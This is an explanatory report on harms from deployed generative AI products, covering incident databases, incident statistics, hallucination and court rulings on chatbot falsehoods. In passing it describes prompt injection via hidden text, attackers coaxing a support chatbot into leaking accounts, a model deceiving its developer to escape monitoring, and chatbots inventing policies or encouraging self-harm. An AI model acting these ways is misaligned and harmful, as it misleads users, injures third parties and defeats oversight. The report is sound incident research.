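# Harms from Deployed Generative AI Products and Whether Oversight Reduces Them

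## What counts as an incident, and what does oversight consist of?

Generative AI products produce text, images, code or actions using a generative model, a program that has learned from large amounts of existing material to produce more of the same kind. They include chatbots, search engines that write answers, image tools, artificial companions, and software agents that carry out tasks for a user. Some of these products have misled, insulted, exposed or injured people. Companies test them before release, monitor them afterwards and have staff check what they produce, and governments have begun to write rules. It is hard to establish whether these measures make harm less frequent or less severe, partly because nobody has a full record of the harm.

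An AI incident can involve a developer, a deployer, users and third parties, as one recorded case shows. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a New York bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses the case as an example for editors of that database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to guess its name from a law firm's client list. The deployer is the organisation that provides the model to users, here the firm, and the users are the lawyers who drafted with it. The third parties are the court and the other participants in the bankruptcy, who did not use the product but were burdened by the defective filing.

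One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The database also uses "deployer" more loosely than most people would, so a scammer who clones a voice counts as one. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed a third party, someone who had not been using the product.

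### Harm, near harm and embarrassment

An incident is an event in which a product in use harmed someone or something. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have done so. The distinction follows the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that count for both: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

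The AI Incident Database uses a different definition, which includes "near harm". Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, which counts as near harm and belongs in the database. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked. This is a sensible editorial rule, but it means the database includes many safeguard failures and hardly any successes, which is awkward for anyone studying oversight.

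Some incidents are product failures and others are misuse, and the two call for different remedies. The bankruptcy motion was a failure in ordinary use. A voice-cloning scam is misuse, and the product may have worked exactly as its makers intended. A more accurate voice model wouldn't stop the scam and would probably help it. Both kinds of incident are common. An automated classification of cases in the AI Incident Database, which covers all AI, not just generative AI, labelled 560 unintentional and 416 intentional. Some cases involve both failure and misuse, such as when an attacker persuades a support chatbot to hand over a customer's account.

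Some failures embarrass a company without clearly injuring anyone, as when a chatbot swears at a customer, who laughs and posts a screenshot. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to count a false or offensive answer only if there is something further, such as a person who relied on it, a leak of private information, an action nobody authorised, or psychological injury. A made-up citation is a product error if a lawyer catches it in a private draft, but becomes an incident if it reaches a court filing. An outage doesn't count, even if thousands of users complain, unless it causes some consequential loss.

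In practice, it is not always clear what counts as an incident. One report in the set that Li and colleagues studied concerned a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The report didn't make clear whether the decision had been wrong, so the researchers assumed the worst and coded it as a significant harm. AIAAIC, another of the public catalogues, avoids the problem by collecting "controversies" as well as incidents, so it includes a fair number of cases that were merely embarrassing.

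It is also unclear what counts as *one* incident. Suppose a product gives ten million answers a day and one in a hundred thousand contains a damaging falsehood. A single fault then harms a hundred users a day. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, call this the problem of multiplicity. Their partial answer is the "variant", a separate event that has the same system, causes and type of harm as a case already on file.

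### The path of one answer

Suppose a customer asks an electricity supplier's chatbot whether it costs anything to leave a contract early. The supplier's software puts a system prompt in front of the question. This is a set of standing instructions that the customer normally never sees, such as to discuss only the supplier's tariffs, be courteous and never promise a refund. The software also searches the supplier's documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them. The model receives all of this as one long text and writes its reply a fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. A filter, which is software that checks inputs or outputs while the product runs, may block or change the reply before it reaches the customer.

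An error can enter at any of these points. Someone at the supplier may write a careless instruction into the system prompt, which then affects every later conversation. The search may return last year's tariff sheet, and even an accurate summary of it can mislead the customer. If the product also reads emails or web pages, an outsider can hide text in them that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. The model can also hallucinate, meaning that it presents a false statement as fact, such as an exit fee that appears in no document. This can happen because a likely continuation need not be true. The filter can let a harmful reply through or block a harmless question, such as one about cutting off the power. The customer can misread a correct answer, or may be using the chatbot to try to get something forbidden.

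An error can be stopped at only a few points. A filter designed to catch abuse or personal data isn't designed to catch a wrong number in a polite sentence. A filter that compares the reply with the retrieved passages could catch an invented fee, but it would miss an outdated fee that a passage supports. The reliable fix is to delete the old tariff sheet before anyone asks. After the filter, only the customer can catch the error, and they asked because they didn't know the answer. If the chatbot can also cancel the contract itself, there may be no one to catch the error before it acts, unless the deployer requires a person to approve the cancellation.

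### Four kinds of oversight

The measures that developers, deployers and governments take fall into four groups according to when they act.

Pre-release review is testing and approval before a product or an update reaches users. It includes red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the product misbehave. Testers can run thousands of awkward inputs under controlled conditions, and the firm can still hold the product back. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list unexpected behaviour, new attacks and unanticipated uses as things that this testing misses. It also can't catch problems that arise later, such as a tariff sheet that goes out of date a month after the test.

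Filters and monitoring take over once the product is running. In the arrangement that Sidhu and colleagues describe, fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower and more expensive ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of the logs pick up patterns that neither noticed. The great advantage is scale, since no staff could read all that traffic. But the traffic is all the firm has. Once a user has copied a forged image out of the product and sent it round a school, the harm happens somewhere the developer's logs do not reach, and the firm learns of it only if somebody complains. Even faults inside the service often come to light that way: Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues (2025) of cloud services for generative AI, in which people and not automated monitors had reported 38.3% of incidents. ("Incident" there is an engineer's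 word for a fault in the service, which may have injured nobody.)

Human review means that a person checks an individual output before anyone relies on it. A competent reviewer can look up whether a cited case exists, which a filter mostly cannot do. But a reviewer who sees only one output cannot know whether many other people received the same wrong answer. Having a person involved also does not guarantee that errors are caught. Lawyers sign court filings, so the filing in the Sullivan & Cromwell case went through at least one person before it reached the court, and it still contained the errors.

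Outside rules are the laws, regulators and courts that bind a firm. They can set conditions for sale or, later, compel reports and impose penalties and damages. Authorities can demand documents that a firm would never publish, but they mostly learn about events above a high threshold. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a firm has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and fifteen to report any other serious incident. These deadlines are part of the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and an amendment has postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI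 Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). California's law covers only a handful of developers of the most advanced models, and it limits a "critical safety incident" to events such as catastrophic harm or a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring. The bankruptcy motion would not meet either law's definition.

The reports also do not reach the public. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's rules do not require the reports to be pooled or published, and that California's law does not require public disclosure. As of May 2026, they had found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting duties in force. New York's duties begin in 2027.

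### How the public databases find their cases

That leaves researchers with three catalogues that draw mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database relies on submissions. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 of them, including 4,932 from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. Editors then decide whether the article describes a specific event, whether AI helped to cause it, and whether the harm is more than ordinary friction, but they do not judge whether the allegation is true. They add later articles about the same event to the same entry.

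AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works in much the same way. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes both as collections of public reports, mostly from news and trade media, with public submission and editorial review.

The OECD's monitor is automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which touch on AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify each article separately, and an event's label can change if most of its articles are classified differently. This produces somewhere between ten and thirty entries a day (the OECD gives both figures on the same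 page). The system gathers articles for four days after an event, so a later story, such as one about the victim suing, is likely to enter as a new event. Li and colleagues left the monitor out of their study, partly because no person reviews the entries. The three collections also overlap, so adding their totals together counts some incidents twice, and the totals are a poor guide to how often harm occurs.

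All three miss cases that companies settle privately. Suppose the electricity customer acts on the wrong answer, loses money and complains. The supplier refunds the loss and adds a small sum, on condition that neither side talks about it. Both parties know that the chatbot caused the loss, and the supplier has a record of the complaint. But no journalist writes about it and no lawyer files a claim, so contributors have nothing to submit and the OECD's software has no article to process. AIAAIC's definition also excludes the case for as long as it stays secret, because it requires that an event "becomes public".

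Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and disclose it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. A harm that is settled quietly drops out at disclosure. Biases at the different stages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a dramatic harm to a well-connected English speaker has a 90% chance of passing each stage, while a dull, private one has a 50% chance. About 53% of the dramatic harms would be recorded, but fewer than 2% of the private ones. If both kinds were equally common, the database would contain about 34 dramatic harms for every private one.

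Secrecy also distorts comparisons between firms. A company that pays promptly and insists on confidentiality will look safer in these records than one that fights customers in open court, even if their products are equally faulty. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, proposes uncovering such cases through a compulsory repository under federal oversight and an anonymous channel where engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear for their jobs.

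## Which incidents are reported most, and are they becoming more frequent?

Deepfakes, scams and other deliberate misuse are the most often reported generative AI incidents, well ahead of false answers from chatbots. The number of AI incidents of all kinds recorded each year rose by more than half in 2024 and again in 2025. These counts don't measure how often the products cause harm, because they depend on which incidents journalists cover and editors record, and because far more people use the products than in 2023.

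### Causes and victims in 499 cases

Li and colleagues produced the most careful breakdown. They identified the generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and coded them by hand. Two researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. For each incident, they recorded who was harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every contributing cause.

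| Where the cause arose | Incidents | Causes within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use 198, undisclosed or unwelcome use 80, improper use 23, disputed use 7 |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination 56, output unfit for the context (such as gibberish) 36, weakness against adversarial prompts 19, failed guardrails 13, poor common sense 2 |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data 86, poor training data 25, resource demands 3 |
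| Release | 9 | Uses the developer didn't foresee 6, unclear information about the product's limits 3 |

The four totals add up to 540, not 499, because an incident can have several causes. For example, when a lawyer files an invented citation, the incident counts under both hallucination and improper use, because the model made up the case and the lawyer didn't check it.

Malicious use contributed to about 40% of the incidents and hallucination to about 11%. Hallucination was a common cause among the 219 incidents involving text, while malicious use was the leading cause for images, video and audio.

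This largely explains why most of the victims were third parties. Someone who clones an executive's voice to defraud a company, or makes a pornographic image of a classmate, gets what they wanted from the product, and the harm falls on someone who never used it. The most common category of harm, which Li and colleagues call harm to autonomy, consists largely of impersonation. In all but one case, it fell on people or organisations other than the product's users. Hallucination was the most frequent cause of harm to people who were using or running a product, since the user who asked for an answer is normally the first to read it and rely on it. Court filings are the main exception, because the user passes the false answer on to others.

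One coding rule may have exaggerated the pattern a little. When an incident involved more than two harms, the researchers kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by how large the affected group was, which favours harms to "society" over harms to a single user. But this rule could hardly have produced a result as lopsided as the one for impersonation.

Li and colleagues contrast their findings with a study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024) of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most victims were the people using the system and most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI itself. A separate study of speech generators supports this explanation, since it also found mostly third-party victims. But some of the difference could come from method, because Velázquez and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, used language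 models to do the classifying.

A bigger problem is the incidents missing from the databases. Deepfakes make good news stories, but developers have little reason to publish the faults they find in testing, and an employee who uses a chatbot against company policy will probably keep quiet about it. Li and colleagues add that harms which build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot or fading skills, may fall mostly on users and have no single event for an editor to record. So third parties are the main victims in the public record, but users could account for more of the total harm than it suggests.

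### How many of these could a deployer have prevented?

The counts don't show exactly how many incidents better models could have prevented, but they do give an upper limit. Only 118 of the 499 incidents (24%) involved a fault in development or evaluation. Even if developers had removed every hallucination, failed guardrail and inappropriate reply, at least three quarters of the incidents would still have had another cause.

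Most cases in the design group concern how a developer gathered its training data, often by copying material from the internet without consent. A deployer that buys access to the finished model can do little about these cases except choose a different supplier.

Malicious use is harder to judge. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse certain requests, close accounts and keep logs. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and no company has these controls over a copy that someone runs at home. In every case where Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to make fake nude images, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. The makers of such tools are deployers too, but they aren't trying to prevent the harm. Often nobody knows which tool was involved. The developer is unknown in more than a third of AI incidents since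 2023, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, by Booth (2026) for TIME.

Guardrails might have helped in more than the 13 incidents coded as guardrail failures. That count excludes tools that had no guardrails, and a reader of news reports usually can't tell whether a product had any. If a scammer makes a deepfake with a commercial product that should have refused, the coders may learn only about the scam.

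Deployers have the most control over the smaller groups. A law firm can address the 23 cases of improper use by requiring someone to look up every citation, and a publisher can address some of the 80 cases of undisclosed use by telling readers that a cover illustration came from an image model. Many harms needed two failures at once, so stopping either failure would have prevented them.

### The yearly counts

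The most quoted figures for the growth of AI incidents come from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which takes them from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, cite 149 for 2023 from the previous year's edition. The totals rose by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. They cover every kind of AI, including robotaxis and facial recognition. Editors keep adding older cases to the database, so figures from different editions are not exactly comparable.

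Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, gives more recent numbers in a quarterly post called *AI Incident Roundup*. The posts list 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025), 108 for November to January (Atherton, February 2026), and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, August 2026). The numbering of the entries implies 109 for February to April. The quarterly count was almost flat for the first nine months and rose by 39 in the last three.

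Part of that jump reflects what the editor chose to research. While looking into fake videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton also searched older coverage for the country's earlier, locally reported cases. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo. Nine date from the weeks before the June 2026 vote and six from 2025, so the search through older coverage explains only some of the cluster. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake-warning failure from 2023, because the roundups group incidents by when they were added to the database, not when they happened. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

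The OECD's automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has broader coverage and much higher counts. Its monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, according to Stanford HAI. By early December 2026 it held about 19,500 incidents and hazards, but the hazards include events in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Entries dated 1 December include a credit-rating agency's stress test of companies that AI might disrupt and a plan to put a data centre into orbit.

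The OECD also notes on the same page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is a useful check on the alarming totals, but it doesn't mean the rate of harm is falling. The share drops whenever newspapers run more AI stories on other subjects, such as AI companies' stock prices, even if the products are no safer.

The mix of reported incidents has shifted as well. Booth describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database by type of risk. The researchers behind the tool had not fully validated it, but its figures show that reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, faster than any other type. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with AI, such as delusions that a chatbot encouraged, rose. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database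 (2026) noted a pronounced cluster of incidents involving software agents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that the shares of some have risen while others have fallen, but these too are shares of media attention.

### Separating harm from use and reporting

A rise in reports can mean three quite different things. People may be using the products more, each use may have become more dangerous, or journalists and editors may be recording a larger share of the harm that occurs. Mengesha and colleagues build their method around this problem, which they borrow from epidemiology. A doctor who sees twice as many cases of a disease also wants to know whether the population has grown and whether more people are getting tested. For AI the relation is:

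reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

Reports rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. If use grew by less than 55% over the same period, reports per use went up. Reports per use would have fallen by about 22% if use had doubled, for example (1.55 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.78).

A 22% fall in reports per use reflects an equal fall in harm per use only if the share of harms that get reported stayed constant. If a given harm became 25% more likely to enter the database, harm per use fell by about 38%. If it became 30% less likely, for example because editors lost interest in routine deepfake scams, harm per use rose by about 11%.

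Doubling is only an assumption, and the real figure depends on the product. Mengesha and colleagues collected figures showing that ChatGPT grew from 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to roughly 850 million that December. But the number of chatbot users is the wrong measure of exposure for a total that also includes robotaxi crashes. Mengesha and colleagues therefore start with a narrow question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. They use an official source where one exists, and otherwise combine partial sources or ask experts. If the highest plausible estimate is more than a hundred times the lowest, they decline to answer the question.

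If a database always misses nine out of ten harms, its totals will be far too low, but comparing two periods will still show the trend correctly. This works only if the share of missed harms stays constant, and Atherton told Booth that part of the recent rise reflects growing media scrutiny of AI.

The two trends together place each question in one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Harm per use | Amount of use | Suggested response |
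|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or flat | Urgent attention, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Falling or flat | Rising | Keep monitoring closely |
| Concentrating | Rising or flat | Falling | Protect the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or flat | Continue as before |

If the evidence can't separate the trends from noise, the question counts as unclassifiable.

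None of the labels describes the amount of harm. A trajectory can be mitigating while the number of victims grows, as self-driving cars illustrate. The number of reports companies filed under US rules that require them to report certain crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, according to estimates that Mengesha and colleagues pieced together from industry figures. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

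Generative AI has no equivalent of those crash reports, and the method works worst where Li and colleagues found the most incidents. Mengesha and colleagues tried it on deepfake scams and on AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial firms, and both were unclassifiable. Attackers don't disclose how many attempts they make, and few people report failed attempts. As a result, nobody can yet say whether the danger per use is rising or falling for the largest single cause in the public record.

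### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues made more progress when they asked how many conversations in 2024 and in 2025 involved a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. Families have sued chatbot companies over several deaths, but the lawsuits are too few to show a trend.

To find a minimum, they first used a language model to search the incident databases for matching entries. In the AI Incident Database, it found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, for a harm count of two. For 2025, it found twelve entries, with a harm count between 10,014 and 110,025.

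The 2025 total looks thousands of times worse because two of the twelve entries produced nearly all of it, not because harm grew that much. One was about OpenAI's published estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. Both were composite stories about a general problem, as was one other entry. Of the remaining nine, six concerned individuals and three described safety tests in which researchers had drawn bad replies out of chatbots. Without the composite stories, the count would have stayed at a handful.

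Duplicates and composite stories distorted the OECD monitor's counts in a different way, making incidents appear to rise about tenfold, from eight matching entries for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed the duplicates and composites, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

For their main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's own figures. In October 2025 the company said that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often successive models gave "undesired" answers in difficult conversations of this kind. The researchers inferred that the rate of such answers was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They then estimated the number of Americans using any chatbot each week, which grew from 34 million in January 2024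 to 243 million in December 2025, and assumed that every company's users and products behaved like OpenAI's.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired answer (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The trajectory is classified as mitigating, meaning that individual conversations became safer while the number of harmful ones rose. Mengesha and colleagues then reran the classification many times with randomly varied estimates, assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The trajectory was mitigating in 58.6% of runs, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%, which is moderate support at best for the mitigating classification.

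Estimated weekly harm also rose and then fell, which the annual totals don't show. Multiplying the same inputs gives about 31,000 undesired conversations a week in January 2024 and about 29,000 a week in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. The calculation assumes that harm rose in proportion to use until July 2025 and dropped only when OpenAI changed its models. If those rates are right, the improvement was larger and more sudden than a comparison of the two years suggests, and it followed the model changes.

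Almost all of the evidence for improvement comes from OpenAI's grading of its own models. The graded conversations were deliberately difficult, so the totals in the millions are probably too high if ordinary conversations are easier to handle. An undesired answer also doesn't necessarily lead to an injury. Other companies may not have improved at all. OpenAI's share of chatbot use had fallen to around 60% by the end of 2025. If the remaining 40% of conversations still went wrong at the old rate, there were about 105,000 undesired conversations a week in December 2025, more than three times the figure for January 2024. Companion apps are a particular concern because they are popular with teenagers and are designed to agree with users. As of May 2026, Google had not released comparable figures for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot.

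## What happens when a product states something false?

Courts have mostly held companies responsible for false statements made by their generative AI products, even when users could have checked the answer. They have also mostly held lawyers responsible for copying such statements into court filings. Hallucinations cause far fewer of the reported incidents than deliberate misuse does, but the incidents they cause are unusually well documented because judges often record what happened.

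### Why models make things up

Training adjusts a language model to give a higher probability to the words that actually come next in its training text. Nothing in this process separately records whether a sentence is true. Many true statements are also likely, because thousands of documents repeat them, so a model rarely gets the capital of France wrong. It is much less reliable on facts that appear in its training text once or not at all.

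In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) expect that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. But most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so developers who train models to score well on them reward guessing.

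A model can invent court citations because it has seen a great many real ones, and they follow a rigid form, with two parties, a volume, a page and a year. It can write a flawless-looking citation for almost any point of law, whether or not a court ever decided such a case. Invented policies arise in much the same way. When a customer asks about something the company's documents don't cover, the model writes what a company of that kind would typically offer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls this confabulation and notes that the invented policy is stated as confidently as a real one. The wording of a question can also prompt a false accusation. "Yes" is a common reply to "Is this company running a scam?", and after "yes" the likeliest continuation is a list of things that scammers do.

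Giving the model source documents makes false statements less common, because the model becomes more likely to repeat the right passage. But it can still depart from the passage at any point. Legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those tools are now a couple of years old, and newer ones may do better.

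Sometimes a product states something false because it repeats a false source. *New sources of inaccuracy?* discusses an example from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, found a real web page with an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers and presented the story as fact.

A product can also state something false when every document it retrieves is accurate. Suppose a search for a publisher returns customer reviews of the publisher and a lawyer's warning about an unrelated firm with a similar name. A sentence that connects the two firms reads as smoothly as one that keeps them separate, so the reply can attribute one firm's misconduct to the other or assert a link between them that no page contains.

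### Customer service and public advice

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. He bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto on that basis. Air Canada then refused his claim because another page of its website ruled out reductions after purchase.

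Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but denied liability for them. The tribunal member wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*). The airline owed its customer reasonable care to ensure that the information there was accurate, and a customer could not be expected to know which of two contradictory pages to believe. Air Canada was liable even though the chatbot's reply had linked to the correct page. Moffatt had claimed 880.36 Canadian dollars, and the tribunal awarded 650.88 in damages.

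This case may not involve hallucination, though commentators often treat it that way, because the chatbot could have been an older program following a badly written script. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The ruling still applies to generative products, because the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on how the software produced the sentence.

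In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built with Microsoft's technology, to help business owners with local rules. In March 2024 reporters from The Markup, a news site that covers technology, tested it and received advice to break the law. According to the chatbot, landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. Because the reporters asked these questions as a test, their findings show a hazard rather than an incident. The city strengthened the warnings on the page and kept the chatbot running for nearly two more years. In January 2026 The Markup reported that the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down to save money and had called it "functionally unusable".

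Cursor, a programming tool, had a similar problem with its support bot in April 2025. A fault was logging customers out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to support and received a reply, signed "Sam", saying that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and the reply did not make clear that Sam was a bot. Customers shared the reply on Reddit, and some said they were cancelling. A co-founder of the company apologised, refunded the customer and promised to label AI replies in future. The episode was over within days, largely because the false policy annoyed many customers and they discussed it online. Moffatt, by contrast, was the only person who read the false promise he received, was pleased with it, and discovered the error only after he had paid for the flights.

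### Accusations against third parties

Unlike a customer who chooses to ask a question, two Munich publishing companies had no part in the exchange when Google's AI Overview described them as fraudsters. *LG München I (2026)*, the judgment of the city's regional court in case 26 O 869/26, describes how Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" when a user typed in the name Verlagshaus24. On 20 January 2026, that search produced an overview that began "Yes" and claimed the publisher was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps, repeated demands to customers who had already paid, and frequent name changes to avoid detection, and it advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second version six days later added the claim that invoices arrived after phone calls nobody could remember.

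The overviews had mixed the publishers up with other companies. None of the linked pages connected the publishers to those companies, and the page that both overviews cited first, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publishers. Their lawyers complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and pointed to an online form, which the lawyers then used. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Later overviews told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

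Google relied on earlier rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, under which a search engine that merely lists other people's pages has to act only once somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to apply them, on the ground that the overview was Google's own statement. It gave three main reasons:

- The overview did not just display results. It answered the query in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice.
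- "Above all", it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Treating it like a list of links would leave the victims without a remedy. They could not sue the linked sites, which had never made the accusation, and Google would have to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

Google also argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court replied that people are normally liable for a false statement even if a reader could have disproved it with more research. German press law applies this rule to front-page headlines, because many readers never turn to the article inside. The court added that the overview read as a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the overview would be much less useful if users had to open every link.

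The resulting preliminary injunction, dated 28 May 2026, forbids Google to repeat most of the claims and sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The disputed texts had disappeared by then, but the court found that the software could produce them again. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers had not asked for damages in these proceedings. Two of their requests failed. One concerned an alleged link to a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove that it was true, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that in June Google called the errors "specific and narrow" and said it planned to appeal.

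Other German courts have taken much the same view. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, cites a Hamburg ruling of September 2025 on a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt ruling from the same month that accepted the principle of liability for a false overview. The surgeon who brought the Frankfurt case lost because the overview was not false. A higher court in Hamm reached a similar result in May 2026 under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationwide.

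OpenAI won the first prominent US defamation case of this kind. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the reply falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The journalist soon established that the claim was false and never published it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Judge Tracie Cason found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen ChatGPT's warnings about inaccurate answers, would not have taken the claim as fact. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the statement had harmed him.

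Differences in law and facts help explain the two outcomes. A German injunction of this kind doesn't require proof of fault, but American defamation law does. The answer about Walters also had only one reader, who didn't believe it, whereas Google published its accusation above the results of a search that Google itself had suggested.

### Should warnings and links limit liability?

The deployers have a serious case. A company can't read every answer before users see it, and most answers are right. A user who has seen a warning and a set of links knows what sort of text they are reading. A Berlin court accepted part of this argument on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume maker had objected that Google's AI answers named cheap imitations of its scents. The court held that users understand such answers as summaries of other people's websites, and it declined to treat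 them as Google's own advertising.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, finds the Berlin view more realistic. It warns that treating every generated sentence as the company's own could greatly expand liability and encourage companies to block too much. It prefers a duty to manage the risk, including by investigating complaints and correcting errors. But SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) points out an important difference between the cases. The perfume dispute was about trademarks, and every statement in those answers linked to a supporting search result, whereas the worst claims in Munich had no source.

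The argument that users can check answers depends on the links supporting those answers, and often they don't. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI start-up Oumi for the New York Times. Oumi found that 91% of the overviews it tested were correct, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones. On those figures, a user who opened every link could confirm only about 40% of all answers (0.91 × 0.44). About 51% would be correct but unsupported, and 9% would be wrong. Lack of support is therefore a poor sign that an answer is false, because most unsupported answers are correct.

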